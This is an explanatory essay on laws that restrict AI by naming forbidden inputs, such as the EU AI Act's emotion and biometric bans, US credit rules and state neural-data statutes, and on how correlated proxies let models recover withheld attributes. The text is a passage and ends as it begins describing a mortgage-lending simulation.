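# Input-based AI prohibitions and the inferences models draw from permitted data

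## How laws prohibit AI uses by naming the input

An input-based prohibition is a legal rule that applies to an artificial intelligence system only if the system uses a named kind of data. The European Union bars employers from using workers' faces and voices to infer their emotions. In the United States, federal rules bar lenders from considering an applicant's race, Colorado and California give special protection to recordings of nerve activity, and some cities forbid their police to use facial recognition. Each of these rules restricts a particular input, but a statistical model can sometimes reach much the same conclusion from other data that the rule does not cover.

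An employer who wants to find out which employees are angry might buy either of two systems. One watches the staff through webcams and classifies their facial expressions. The other passes their emails to a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, able to read and write it) and asks whether the writer of each one is angry. Both produce the same record, a list of names with an anger score beside each. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, prohibits the webcam system, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's published interpretation, the prohibition does not cover the email system.

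The emails are a permitted input, meaning data that the prohibition does not cover. They are also a proxy, meaning one or more permitted inputs that carry information about an attribute the rule withholds. In lending or hiring, that attribute is usually a protected attribute, a personal characteristic that the law shields, such as race, sex, religion or health. Anger is not a protected attribute in that sense. The AI Act shields it only in certain places and only against certain ways of detecting it.

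A legislator who wanted to deal with the two anger systems could write four kinds of rule, and they give different answers.

| Kind of rule | It applies when | Effect on the two anger systems |
|---|---|---|
| Input-based prohibition | a system uses a named kind of data | A ban on analysing employees' faces stops the webcam system and leaves the email system alone |
| Inference-based rule | a system derives a named fact about a person, whatever data it used | A ban on inferring employees' emotions stops both |
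| Outcome-based rule | the results of decisions show a named pattern, such as different approval rates between groups | A rule against unequal promotion rates for women and men reaches either system, but only if its scores hold one sex back |
| Capability-based rule | a system can do or produce a named thing | A ban on selling software able to rate employees' anger catches both, even if no employer switches the feature on |

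Few real provisions name only an input. The EU rule on emotions names an inference (emotions), a place (work or school) and, on the Commission's reading, an input (biometric data, roughly data about the body and how it moves). A system falls under the ban only if all three are present, so one that doesn't use biometric data falls outside it, however clearly it draws the inference that worried the legislator. It therefore makes sense to class the rule as input-based, even though half its wording is about the inference and the place.

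### Emotions at work and at school

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices that the EU bans outright. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, now counts nine, the first eight of which have applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(f) bans marketing, putting into service or using an AI system "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains each condition separately and states that all of them must be met for the ban to apply.

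The ban binds both the provider, who puts the system on the market, and the deployer, here the employer or school that runs it. It covers systems that infer emotions, which the Commission takes to include identifying them. A system identifies an emotion when it matches a voice or face to an emotion programmed in beforehand, and infers one when it works the emotion out, typically from patterns it has learned. The list of emotions is open and includes happiness, anger, shame and amusement. Relabelling anger as an "angry attitude" does not avoid the ban. The ban does not cover physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a camera may monitor a lorry driver for drowsiness. Nor does it cover merely detecting an obvious expression, so a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but software that concludes a newsreader is happy has inferred an emotion.

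*Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection, notes that expressions of pain and tiredness are easy to mistake for emotions, and that the law leaves open whether a mood counts as one. It also expresses doubt that the ban in Article 5(1)(f) covers inferring intentions, as when software watches an employee's face during video calls and predicts a resignation. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system mentions both emotions and intentions, but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Dutch data protection authority takes the ban to cover both, and the Commission writes as if it does (in paragraphs 245 and 247) without explaining why.

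The workplace condition is broad, covering virtual workspaces, the self-employed, volunteers and job applicants. The ban depends on whose emotions the system reads. According to the European Commission, a call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but may use voice recognition to track its customers' anger. A language-learning app may read its users' emotions unless a school requires its students to use it. The medical and safety exception is narrow. Therapeutic use means certified medical devices, and safety means the protection of life and health, so a shop worried about theft cannot invoke it. Systems that look for burnout or depression among staff remain banned.

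The ban in Article 5(1)(f) refers to AI systems that infer emotions and does not mention biometric data. The limit to biometric data comes from Article 3(39), which defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". The Act uses that defined term in its list of high-risk systems and in its duty to inform people exposed to such systems, but not in the ban, and a lawyer could well argue that the legislator chose the wider wording on purpose. The European Commission acknowledges the mismatch in paragraph 244 of the Guidelines. In paragraph 245 it nevertheless applies the limit to the ban "for consistency reasons", so that the ban has a similar scope to the other rules on emotion recognition. Under paragraph 265, the ban does not cover systems that infer emotions and sentiments "not on the basis of biometric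 data".

The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its binding articles, only partly support the Commission's reading. Recital 44 ties its concern about discrimination and intrusion to inferences from biometric data, which supports that reading. But when it calls for a ban on systems that detect people's emotional state at work or in education, it names no kind of data. It also bases the ban partly on the imbalance of power between employer and employee, which is no smaller when the employer reads emails instead of faces. The Commission notes in its Guidelines that they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. An employer who runs the email system is therefore relying on an interpretation that the Act's wording allows but does not require.

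The email system falls outside Article 5 under the general statement in paragraph 265, but none of the Commission's examples resembles it. The Commission's example of a text system that is not prohibited analyses an article to define its style or tone, which is very different from scoring named employees on their correspondence. Even outside Article 5, an employer who uses the email system to monitor or evaluate staff may well be running a high-risk system under the Act's separate heading for employment, which brings duties of documentation and human oversight. The EU's data protection law applies to the emails in any case.

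### Where biometric data begins and ends

Much therefore depends on the definition of biometric data. Article 3(34) of the AI Act defines it as personal data resulting from specific technical processing and relating to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images and fingerprint data. The difficult term is "behavioural", in which the European Commission includes gait, voice, signatures, eye movements and keystrokes, along with heartbeats and electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

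Software that infers an employee's anger from the timing of keystrokes in an email uses biometric data, so the ban applies. It does not apply if the software infers the anger only from the email's text. The same distinction could be drawn for a phone call, because pitch and loudness belong to the voice, which is biometric, while a transcript is text. On the Commission's logic, the ban would not cover an employer who analyses only the transcript, at least if the system that makes the transcript does not also judge the tone.

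Newer guidance keeps this distinction and adds some detail. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May 2026, add click patterns to the list of behavioural biometrics and stylometry to the text-based methods that do not count as biometric. Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style, including features such as sentence length and favourite words. It is an awkward case because how a person writes is surely a behaviour, and scholars have long used stylometry to work out who wrote anonymous texts. The Commission seems to base the distinction on physical movement, since it describes behavioural biometrics as concerned with "movements, gestures, and motor-skills". That test is workable, but it leaves open whether an employee has more reason to object to the timing of keystrokes than to a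 machine's reading of every message.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, defines biometric data in nearly the same words as the AI Act, but adds that the data must "allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person. This condition makes sense for the GDPR, which treats biometric data as a sensitive category only when someone processes it to identify a person uniquely. Because the AI Act has no such condition, a camera that records frowns at a resolution too low to tell employees apart may handle biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

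The Future of Privacy Forum objects that the European Commission gives too little attention to recital 14 of the AI Act, under which biometric data should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR's definition. If a court read this as importing the GDPR's identification condition, the ban would not cover emotion recognition systems that cannot identify anyone. In its 2026 draft, the Commission cites the same recital to argue that the Act's definition is wider than the GDPR's, because the Act is meant to cover systems that use biometric data for purposes other than identification. The Commission is probably right. Recital 14 also mentions emotion recognition as a use of biometric data, and a definition limited to identification would leave the emotion rules with rather little to regulate.

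In 2022, before the AI Act, the Hungarian data protection authority examined Budapest Bank's use of AI to analyse emotions in recorded voices. As the Future of Privacy Forum recounts, the authority found several breaches of the GDPR and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice analysis. It treated the recordings as ordinary personal data rather than biometric data, and weighed the bank's interests against those of its customers and employees, stressing the employees' subordinate position. The same reasoning would apply to emails with little change. The AI Act's ban gives employers a clearer rule in advance, but whether it applies depends on the type of data analysed.

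### Sorting people by race, belief or sexual orientation

Article 5(1)(g) explicitly names biometric data as the input. It prohibits systems that use this data to categorise people individually in order to work out their race, politics, religion or philosophical convictions, sexual orientation or sex life, or trade union membership. The European Commission describes the same structure for the related category of high-risk systems, in which "biometric data must be used as an input" and the sensitive attribute is the output.

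Defining the prohibition by input produces some odd results. Paragraph 277 of the 2025 Guidelines excludes categorisation by social media activity and by clothes or accessories, "such as scarfs or crosses". A cross on a chain is far better evidence of a person's religion than the shape of their face, yet the prohibition covers a system that claims to sort passers-by into believers and others from their faces, but not one that does so by looking for crosses. The prohibition also covers tattoos. The European Commission's examples of banned systems include one that claims to deduce religious orientation from tattoos or faces. The word "claims" suggests that a vendor cannot escape the ban by showing that the product does not work.

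On social media, whether Article 5(1)(g) prohibits guessing a user's politics depends on the data used. The Commission's Guidelines treat as prohibited a system that analyses the faces in users' uploaded photos to guess their political orientation and send them targeted political messages. Article 5(1)(g) does not apply if an advertiser makes the same guess from what those users write, like and follow, though other EU rules on advertising and data protection may. The 2026 draft gives a similar example for high-risk systems. The Commission excludes a content moderation tool from the biometric category even if it scans text and pictures and sorts them in ways that reveal political opinions, because the sorting does not use biometric data.

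The prohibition also depends on what the system infers. According to the European Commission, a system that claims to deduce race from a voice is prohibited, but one that categorises people by skin or eye colour is not. This is presumably because skin colour is a physical description and race is a further conclusion, but anyone who has the description can draw that conclusion without AI. The list of attributes that systems may not infer does not include health, age or gender. In the 2026 draft, a system that infers early signs of disease from a patient's gait is high-risk, so it is lawful if it meets the Act's requirements. A system that infers a customer's gender from keystrokes does not fall under the high-risk heading for biometric categorisation.

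Some of the exclusions have good reasons. The ban applies only to systems that categorise individuals, so it does not cover a system that characterises a whole group without examining its members. It exempts features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, such as a filter that lets shoppers preview a product on their face. It also exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The European Commission defends this last exemption on grounds of fairness, since a developer who wants to know whether a training set underrepresents an ethnic group must first label the images by ethnic group.

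### Crime prediction and the word "solely"

A system can avoid the prohibitions in points (f) and (g) by not using a certain input, but it can avoid the one in Article 5(1)(d) by adding an input. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling, a term that the AI Act borrows from the GDPR, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or movements. Recital 42's examples of the characteristics are nationality, place of birth, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

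The ban covers predictions of crime based "solely" on personal characteristics. The European Commission's standard example is a police force that predicts terrorism from only age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Read literally, "solely" would let a developer avoid the ban by adding one token variable of another kind. The Commission therefore requires, in paragraph 202, that any other elements be "real, substantial and meaningful", and suggests that objective and verifiable facts established beforehand are the most likely to qualify. The Act itself makes one exception, for systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

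In the Commission's examples, a system may still use a lot of personal data when such facts are present. A judge deciding whether to detain a suspect before trial may consult a risk tool trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases, together with age group, social behaviour, income and employment status. Several of these closely resemble the characteristics in recital 42, but their use is acceptable here because the judge's decision has other valid grounds and the tool only assists it. A tax authority that screens every taxpayer for possible fraud offences using double nationality, place of birth, number of children and "opaque variables" has no such grounds, and the Commission expects the ban to cover its system.

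Location data can fall inside or outside the prohibition. A map that scores a city's districts by burglary rate is outside it because the map assesses no individual. But if a system uses a district's score as one feature in the profile of a person who lives there, the European Commission treats the whole system as person-based. This is one of the few places in the Guidelines where a permitted input stops being permitted because of how the system uses it, and it comes close to an inference-based rule.

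The Commission does not say how to measure "meaningful". Suppose a model uses forty personal characteristics and one verified fact, such as that someone saw the suspect near the scene. If the fact barely changes the score, it is unclear whether the prediction still rests solely on the profile. A statistician could at least measure the fact's effect by removing it, running the model again and seeing how far the predictions change, but the Guidelines do not require such a test. They leave the question to case-by-case assessment, which lets a regulator reject token additions but gives a developer little idea of how much is enough.

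### What changed in 2026

The EU has since amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It changed Article 5 only by adding prohibitions. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a hosted copy of the official text, contains the consolidated changes. New points (ba) and (bb) cover AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images of real people or child sexual abuse material. They have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Points (d), (f) and (g) keep their original wording. The definitions of biometric data, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation are also unchanged, since the amendments to Article 3 deal with safety components and company sizes.

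The amendments postpone the obligations for high-risk systems, so an emotion recognition system that falls outside the ban, for example because it watches customers, will have to meet those obligations later than the legislator first planned. The amendments do not postpone the duty under Article 50 of the Act for deployers of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems to inform the people exposed to them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that this duty applies from 2 August 2026. The same definition of an emotion recognition system applies here, and it requires biometric data. The employer with the email system therefore has no duty under that paragraph of Article 50 to tell staff that a machine is assessing their mood, although data protection law may well require it.

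### Race in credit decisions

American credit law contains an older and simpler input rule. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. Regulation B, which implements the Act, bars creditors from considering an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, except where the law permits or requires it. Creditors generally may not ask for this information either. The main exceptions are for monitoring. Mortgage lenders, for example, have to collect applicants' race and sex so that regulators can check for discrimination.

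Regulation B forbids using the protected attribute itself as an input, whereas the EU's emotion ban forbids using signals from which a system would infer emotion, since nobody records emotions in a column that could be deleted. A lender can comply with Regulation B's instruction by keeping one column out of the model. This instruction does not mention postcodes, shopping habits or first names, although a lender who deliberately uses one of these as a stand-in for race is discriminating on the basis of race under the statute. The EU rule covers signals ranging from faces to heartbeats, but excludes everything a person writes.

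European credit law combines the two approaches. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, as the European Commission summarises it, limits creditworthiness assessments to relevant information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. It excludes the special categories of personal data, the GDPR's list of sensitive facts such as ethnic origin, religion and health, and forbids lenders to obtain information from social networks. The ban on social network data removes one source from which a model could infer those sensitive facts. Because the directive also defines what lenders may use, they may use an unforeseen proxy only if it is relevant, though bank transactions and spending would often meet that test.

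### Neural data in Colorado and California

The newest input rules in American law cover data from the nervous system. They respond to consumer devices, such as headbands that record EEG for meditation or sleep, which mostly fall outside medical privacy law. Colorado in April 2024 and California that September amended their privacy statutes to classify neural data as sensitive. This classification does not ban the use of neural data, but it requires a company in Colorado to get the consumer's consent before processing it and lets a consumer in California tell a business to limit its use. Because the extra protection attaches to a named input, the definition of neural data determines what the rules cover, as it would in a prohibition.

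Both definitions of neural data cover information generated by measuring the activity of a person's central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) or peripheral nervous system (the nerves in the rest of the body). Colorado adds that a device must be able to process the information or help process it. Colorado also treats neural data as a type of "biological data", which it defines as including only data that someone uses or intends to use for identification. This condition is close to the one in the GDPR that the AI Act leaves out, and it similarly narrows what the law covers. A headband that estimates how well its wearer is concentrating, without trying to identify the wearer, may therefore handle no neural data that Colorado protects.

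California's statute has no identification condition, but as enacted it covers only information that is "not inferred from nonneural information". It therefore expressly excludes a mental state that a company infers from other data. Colorado's text has no such clause, but it would probably exclude most proxies too, since a guess based on someone's messages is hardly information generated by measuring the activity of their nerves.

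Without the exclusion or some other limit, a chess score or a shopping list could count as evidence of neural activity, because almost any behaviour begins in the nervous system. The exclusion also means that different rules can apply to two companies that hold the same conclusion about the same person. If a headband maker in California records a customer's EEG to estimate stress, the recording is neural data and the customer can limit what the company does with it. A company that estimates the same customer's stress from typed messages holds no neural data, although the estimate may still be ordinary personal information under the state's privacy law.

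## How a withheld attribute returns through correlated inputs

A company that estimates stress from typed messages, without recording the brain, relies on a correlation between words and mental state. A lender's model can use a similar correlation between postcode and race. Most such correlations are weak, since one purchase or website visit reveals little about a person's sex, race or health. They matter for input-based prohibitions because a model can combine hundreds of them, and because they can affect its output even if the program never calculates the withheld attribute.

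### How weak cues add up

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give an example in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. When they wrote it, visiting pinterest.com in the United States was slightly correlated with being female. One visit is a poor basis for guessing anyone's gender, but a browsing history contains many such cues, and each one makes the guess more accurate.

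A simplified case shows how quickly correlated inputs can reveal a withheld attribute. Suppose people belong to one of two equally large groups, and each of several yes-or-no cues points to a person's true group 60% of the time. Suppose also that the cues err independently, so when one is wrong, another is no more likely to be wrong. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote, which assigns each person to the group that most of the cues point to.

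| Number of independent cues | How often the majority vote is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

With 25 cues, an average of 15 point the right way, and a majority requires 13. The count typically varies by about 2.4 from person to person, so the vote still fails fairly often. With 101 cues, the average is about 61, a majority requires 51, and the count varies by only about 5. Adding cues makes the vote more reliable because the average margin grows in proportion to the number of cues, while the variation grows only with the square root of that number.

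The larger the majority, the more reliable the result. Each cue multiplies the odds by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4) in favour of the group it points to. A vote of 13 to 12 leaves the odds at 1.5 to 1, the same as a single cue, but a vote of 18 to 7 puts them at about 86 to 1. A firm that only needs to find some members of a group can act only on the lopsided votes.

Real cues overlap, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent ones would. If two websites attract exactly the same visitors, the second adds nothing to the first. Even if every pair of cues has a correlation of only 0.1 among people of the same group, *n* cues are equivalent to only about *n* / (1 + 0.1(*n* − 1)) independent ones. At that correlation, 25 cues are equivalent to about seven independent cues, 101 are equivalent to about nine, and no number is equivalent to more than ten. The accuracy of a majority vote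 then levels off at roughly three-quarters. A trained model can do better than a plain vote by giving less weight to cues that repeat each other, but it still needs cues that add new information.

Some cues reveal more together than the sum of what each reveals alone. Suppose members of one group always give the same answer to two yes-or-no questions, members of another always give different answers, and half of each group says yes to each question. The two answers together identify a person's group with certainty, even though each alone reveals nothing about it. A compliance officer who checks each column of a dataset separately for correlation with race would miss this kind of proxy.

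### An insurer that does not know its customers' sex

A model can also reproduce the effect of an attribute even if nobody tries to guess it. Suppose that male drivers cost a car insurer 200 a year on average and female drivers 100, wherever they live. Half of all drivers are men, but men make up 80% of drivers in the city and 20% in the country. The law, like that of the EU, forbids the insurer to use sex, so its model uses only where each driver lives.

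| Driver | Share of all drivers | Expected cost | Price based on place alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in the city | 40% | 200 | 180 |
| Woman in the city | 10% | 100 | 180 |
| Man in the country | 10% | 200 | 120 |
| Woman in the country | 40% | 100 | 120 |

The model charges 180 in the city because that is what the average city driver costs (80% men at 200 plus 20% women at 100). It charges 120 in the country for the same reason, although place itself has no effect on cost. Men now pay 168 on average and women 132, so withholding sex has narrowed the gap between them from 100 to 36. But the rule has made women in the city worse off. They would pay 100 if the insurer openly used sex, and now pay 180 because most city drivers are men.

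Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When a model leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, any included variable correlated with the omitted one picks up part of its effect. In a regression of cost on place alone, living in the city appears to add 60 to cost. This is the true effect of being male (100) multiplied by the difference in the share of men between city and country (0.8 − 0.2). Adding sex to the regression reduces the estimated effect of the city to zero.

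Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, write the general formula. The price for a person with permitted inputs *x* is

$$\text{price}(x)=\sum_{d}\;\text{expected cost}(x,d)\times P(d\mid x)$$

where *d* runs over the values of the protected attribute and *P*(*d* | *x*) is the probability of each value given the inputs. The formula contains a guess at the driver's sex, yet the insurer's software never calculates one. It averages the past claims of city drivers, and that average already reflects how many of them are men. Actuaries have proposed corrected formulas, such as the "discrimination-free" price in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), which here would charge everyone 150.

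Real cases are harder to interpret because the permitted input usually has some effect of its own. If city driving added 50 to everyone's costs, the model would charge 110 more in the city than in the country, and the price alone would not reveal that 60 of this came from sex. The obvious check is to add the attribute back to the model and see which coefficients change. A 2023 draft rule from Colorado's insurance regulator would have life insurers do this by fitting one model with race and one without, and treating a change in the coefficient of any non-traditional variable as evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination. Insurers often do not know their customers' race, so the draft has them infer it from first names, surnames and addresses.

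Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, applied a version of this check to the prices that 34 car insurers in Illinois quoted for one standard driver across 923 zip codes. They regressed each insurer's quotes on the state's measure of local claims costs, then added an indicator for zip codes where at least half the residents are not white. For 16 insurers, the coefficient on local claims costs changed by more than 10%, the threshold Huang and Hooker chose for a meaningful change. The usual significance test would have flagged none of them, because it treats the two regressions as independent although both are fitted to the same prices.

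The statistical correction is more convincing than the conclusion about the 16 insurers. Huang and Hooker acknowledge that they used neighbourhood averages, had only two control variables and could not see the insurers' own risk data. Their audit may therefore also suffer from omitted-variable bias, because the racial indicator may have picked up other factors the insurers use to set prices.

### What deleting a column leaves behind

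Information theory offers a way to measure how much the permitted inputs still reveal. The mutual information between an attribute *A* and inputs *X* is a measure, in bits, of how much knowing one tells an observer about the other:

$$I(A;X)=\sum_{a,x}p(a,x)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,x)}{p(a)\,p(x)}=H(A)-H(A\mid X)$$

Here *p*(*a*, *x*) is the share of people with both attribute value *a* and input *x*, while *p*(*a*) and *p*(*x*) are the shares with each. The entropy *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about the attribute before the inputs are known, and *H*(*A* | *X*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the inputs are independent of the attribute, the fraction always equals 1, so its logarithm and the mutual information are both 0.

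In the insurance example, the insurer starts with even odds on a driver's sex, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing where the driver lives changes the odds to 80 to 20 one way or the other and reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so location carries 0.28 bits of information about sex. A cue that is right 60% of the time carries only 0.03 bits.

Deleting the sex column from the insurer's database does not change where men and women live, so these quantities, including the 0.28 bits, stay the same. Cofone (2019) concludes in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that legal rules that block information about protected categories will rarely protect people effectively, because other information will act as a proxy.

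Mutual information also gives the exact effect of a rule that withholds a signal, such as the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work. If *S* is the forbidden signal, here the face, and *X* the data that the employer may still use, the ban removes

$$I(A;X,S)-I(A;X)=I(A;S\mid X)$$

which is the information that the face adds to what the emails already reveal. If employees write as angrily as they look, the ban removes very little. It removes a great deal if they scowl at the screen and then type something polite.

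There is also an upper limit on what a model can recover. The data-processing inequality states that for any calculation *f* that receives only *X*,

$$I(A;f(X))\le I(A;X)$$

Processing can rearrange or lose information in the inputs, but cannot add to it. Even a more advanced model could not help the insurer guess a driver's sex from place alone with better than 80% accuracy. An input rule can thus offer a guarantee that better models will not weaken, if it permits so little data that the remaining inputs reveal almost nothing about the attribute.

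The guarantee holds only while the inputs stay the same. Adding a column can raise the limit but never lower it. General knowledge, such as the fact that city drivers are mostly men, helps a model reach the limit but not exceed it. But if a language model memorised facts about a particular customer during training, those facts act as an extra input that the insurer never supplied.

At the other extreme, the permitted inputs may reveal the withheld attribute almost completely. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork and colleagues describe discrimination based on a "redundant encoding", in which a decision-maker replaces an explicit test for group membership with one that is "in practice, essentially equivalent". They argue that months or years of online activity may well contain such an encoding of sexual orientation, so deleting the relevant fields from a Facebook profile would almost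 certainly not hide it. They also give redlining, the refusal of financial services to neighbourhoods because of who lives there, as a well-known example. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) uses the term more loosely, for any way of predicting protected attributes from other features. The insurer's use of place fits only this looser sense, because predicting sex from place gives the wrong answer for one driver in five.

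### When a proxy becomes proxy discrimination

Using a proxy is not necessarily wrongful. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms members of a protected group and whose usefulness to the discriminator derives, at least in part, "from the very fact that it produces a disparate ...". The discriminator does not have to intend that result. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful regardless of why it is useful, if it disproportionately harms a protected group and lacks a good enough justification.

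They illustrate it with a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA genetic variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because it tracks family history, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic information. It is probably not discriminating by proxy on race, even if most of the people who pay more are Black. Membership would stop predicting claims if the model already included each applicant's genetic risk, but would predict them just as well if the model included each applicant's race instead.

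The same reasoning applies to the car insurer. Imagine a second country where men and women who live in the same place cost the same to insure, but city drivers cost 180 and country drivers 120 because city roads are more dangerous. Men still make up 80% of city drivers. An insurer there would charge the same prices as the first one, and men would again pay 36 more than women on average. Only the first insurer is discriminating by proxy, because place predicts cost through sex only in the first country. An inspector could not distinguish the two insurers by their models, inputs or prices. The inspector would need claims data broken down by sex, and a rule that stops insurers from collecting customers' sex would also prevent this check.

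Prince and Schwarcz argue that AI makes unintentional proxy discrimination "virtually inevitable" when the law withholds a trait that is "directly predictive", meaning that no permitted data captures its predictive power more directly. The clearest case is a trait that causes the outcome. People with the relevant form of the gene for Huntington's disease essentially always develop it, so a model without genetic test results will give weight to any data correlated with them, such as visits to a support group's website. A trait can also be directly predictive because it stands in for something hard to measure, such as how carefully someone drives. Sex predicts car accidents partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men.

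Prince and Schwarcz's claim that proxy discrimination is inevitable is weaker where the trait matters only through something a firm could measure instead. If a job requires tall employees and the model has no data on height, it may use viewing habits as a proxy for sex and sex as a proxy for height. Giving the model data on height makes these proxies unnecessary. More data can therefore reduce proxy discrimination as well as increase it, and devices that record how people brake may eventually reduce the use of proxies for sex in car insurance. "Inevitable" is also slightly too strong for directly predictive traits, since the data-processing inequality rules out any proxy when the permitted inputs carry no information about the trait. That exception is unlikely to matter much for the firms Prince and Schwarcz have in mind, which have vast and growing datasets.

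### Present, extractable or used

Arguments about proxies often conflate three claims, each of which can be true without the next. The first is that the permitted data contains information about the attribute. This is a fact about the population, and mutual information measures it. The second is that a particular model can extract that information. The third, and strongest, is that the model uses it to reach its output.

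Mutual information measures how much information is present, regardless of how much computation it takes to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. Someone with unlimited computing power could decipher them, but a realistic eavesdropper learns nothing until a program decrypts them. The paper therefore defines a measure of the information that a limited class of models can use. Under this definition, processing can create usable information, even though the data-processing inequality means it cannot increase mutual information. The two results are compatible because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, a useful transformation makes existing information easier to use without adding new information.

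An input rule can therefore weaken even if the permitted data stays the same. A collection of emails may have contained the same clues to its writers' health in 2010 as it does now, but programs then could extract far fewer of them. Tests on today's models show what those models can extract. The mutual information sets the limit for later models, but it is much harder to estimate for something as complex as text.

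A model does not necessarily use an attribute that it could infer from its inputs. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bank that knows its applicants' zip codes, two of which are mainly white and two mainly Black. If the bank lends only in the mainly white zip codes, it infers race and uses it. If it lends in one mainly white and one mainly Black zip code, perhaps because both are suburbs, it could have inferred race but did not.

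A bank might use zip codes as a proxy for race, then hide the discrimination by offering loans to people who have shown little interest in one and will probably refuse. If half of each group is keen to borrow, for example, the bank could make offers to the keen applicants in white areas and the reluctant ones in Black areas. Half of each group would then receive an offer, so comparing approval rates would not reveal the discrimination.

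Datta and colleagues distinguish the devious bank from the innocent one by looking inside the program. Their test for proxy use searches for an intermediate computation that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the final output. They measure association by mutual information, rescaled to run from 0 (independent) to 1 (a perfect proxy). They measure influence by replacing one person's intermediate result with that of another person chosen at random and recording how often the output changes. In the car insurance example, the association between place and sex is 0.16, and swapping a driver's place for a random one changes the price half the time. Whether this counts as proxy use depends on the thresholds the tester picks.

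The computation and the attribute must each predict the other. Without this condition, almost any rich set of inputs would count as a proxy for race, including the innocent bank's zip codes. Even so, the test covers more than Prince and Schwarcz's definition. It would give the same result for both car insurers, since it does not depend on why place predicts cost. Datta and colleagues leave people to decide whether a given use is acceptable, for instance because of business necessity.

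The test also has practical limits because it requires the program's code, a dataset that records the protected attribute and the company's cooperation. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on what a program computes can satisfy four reasonable conditions at once, so their definition depends partly on how the program is written. Two programs that make the same decision about every applicant may therefore get different results. The search also considers one expression at a time, so it can miss many weak proxies that matter only in combination. This is a serious gap because weak cues can together predict a protected attribute well.

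### Rare traits

The examples so far have mostly involved groups of equal size. But many of the traits people most want to keep private, such as a particular illness, are rare, and rare traits are much harder to infer reliably about individuals.

Suppose that 3% of people have a trait, and that a model flags 90% of the people who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who do not (its specificity). Among 1,000 people, 30 have the trait, and the model flags 27 of them. It also flags 97 of the 970 who do not have it. Only 27 of the 124 flagged people have the trait, so the model's positive predictive value, the share of its positive calls that are correct, is about 22%.

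A vendor could truthfully advertise the same model as 90% accurate. But a program that always answered "no" would be 97% accurate and identify nobody who has the trait, so accuracy is a poor measure of inferences about rare traits. In the cue-counting example, a majority of one vote makes membership more likely than not when the two groups are equal in size, but when only 3% of people have the trait, the yes votes must outnumber the no votes by at least nine, for example 17 to 8.

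An inference with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. The flagged people are about seven times as likely to have the condition as people in general, which may be enough for an advertiser who loses a fraction of a cent on each mistake. But if an employer rejects every applicant the model flags, nearly four out of five of those rejected do not have the condition.

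## What happens when protected inputs are withheld from decisions

To measure the effect of banning an input, researchers need to compare the same decision made with and without it. A lender or insurer that obeys the law can supply only the version without it. Researchers have therefore reconstructed the missing version from old records, or compared decisions before and after a law banned an input. In one unusual case, a company offered both versions at the same time. The results differ, and much of the difference depends on whether the remaining inputs make a group look better or worse than it is.

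### Hiding race from a mortgage lender

In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis simulates a hypothetical lender using real mortgage applications. The data come from a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston survey of lenders about applications from 1990. The dataset is unusually detailed, with about 3,000 cases and more than 40 variables. It covers credit history, debts, employment and the property, and records each applicant's race, sex, age and marital status. The lender trains a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 applicants. Gillis then applies the model to another 2,000 and compares the default risk it predicts for white and minority applicants. Applicants with a higher predicted risk are charged a higher interest rate.

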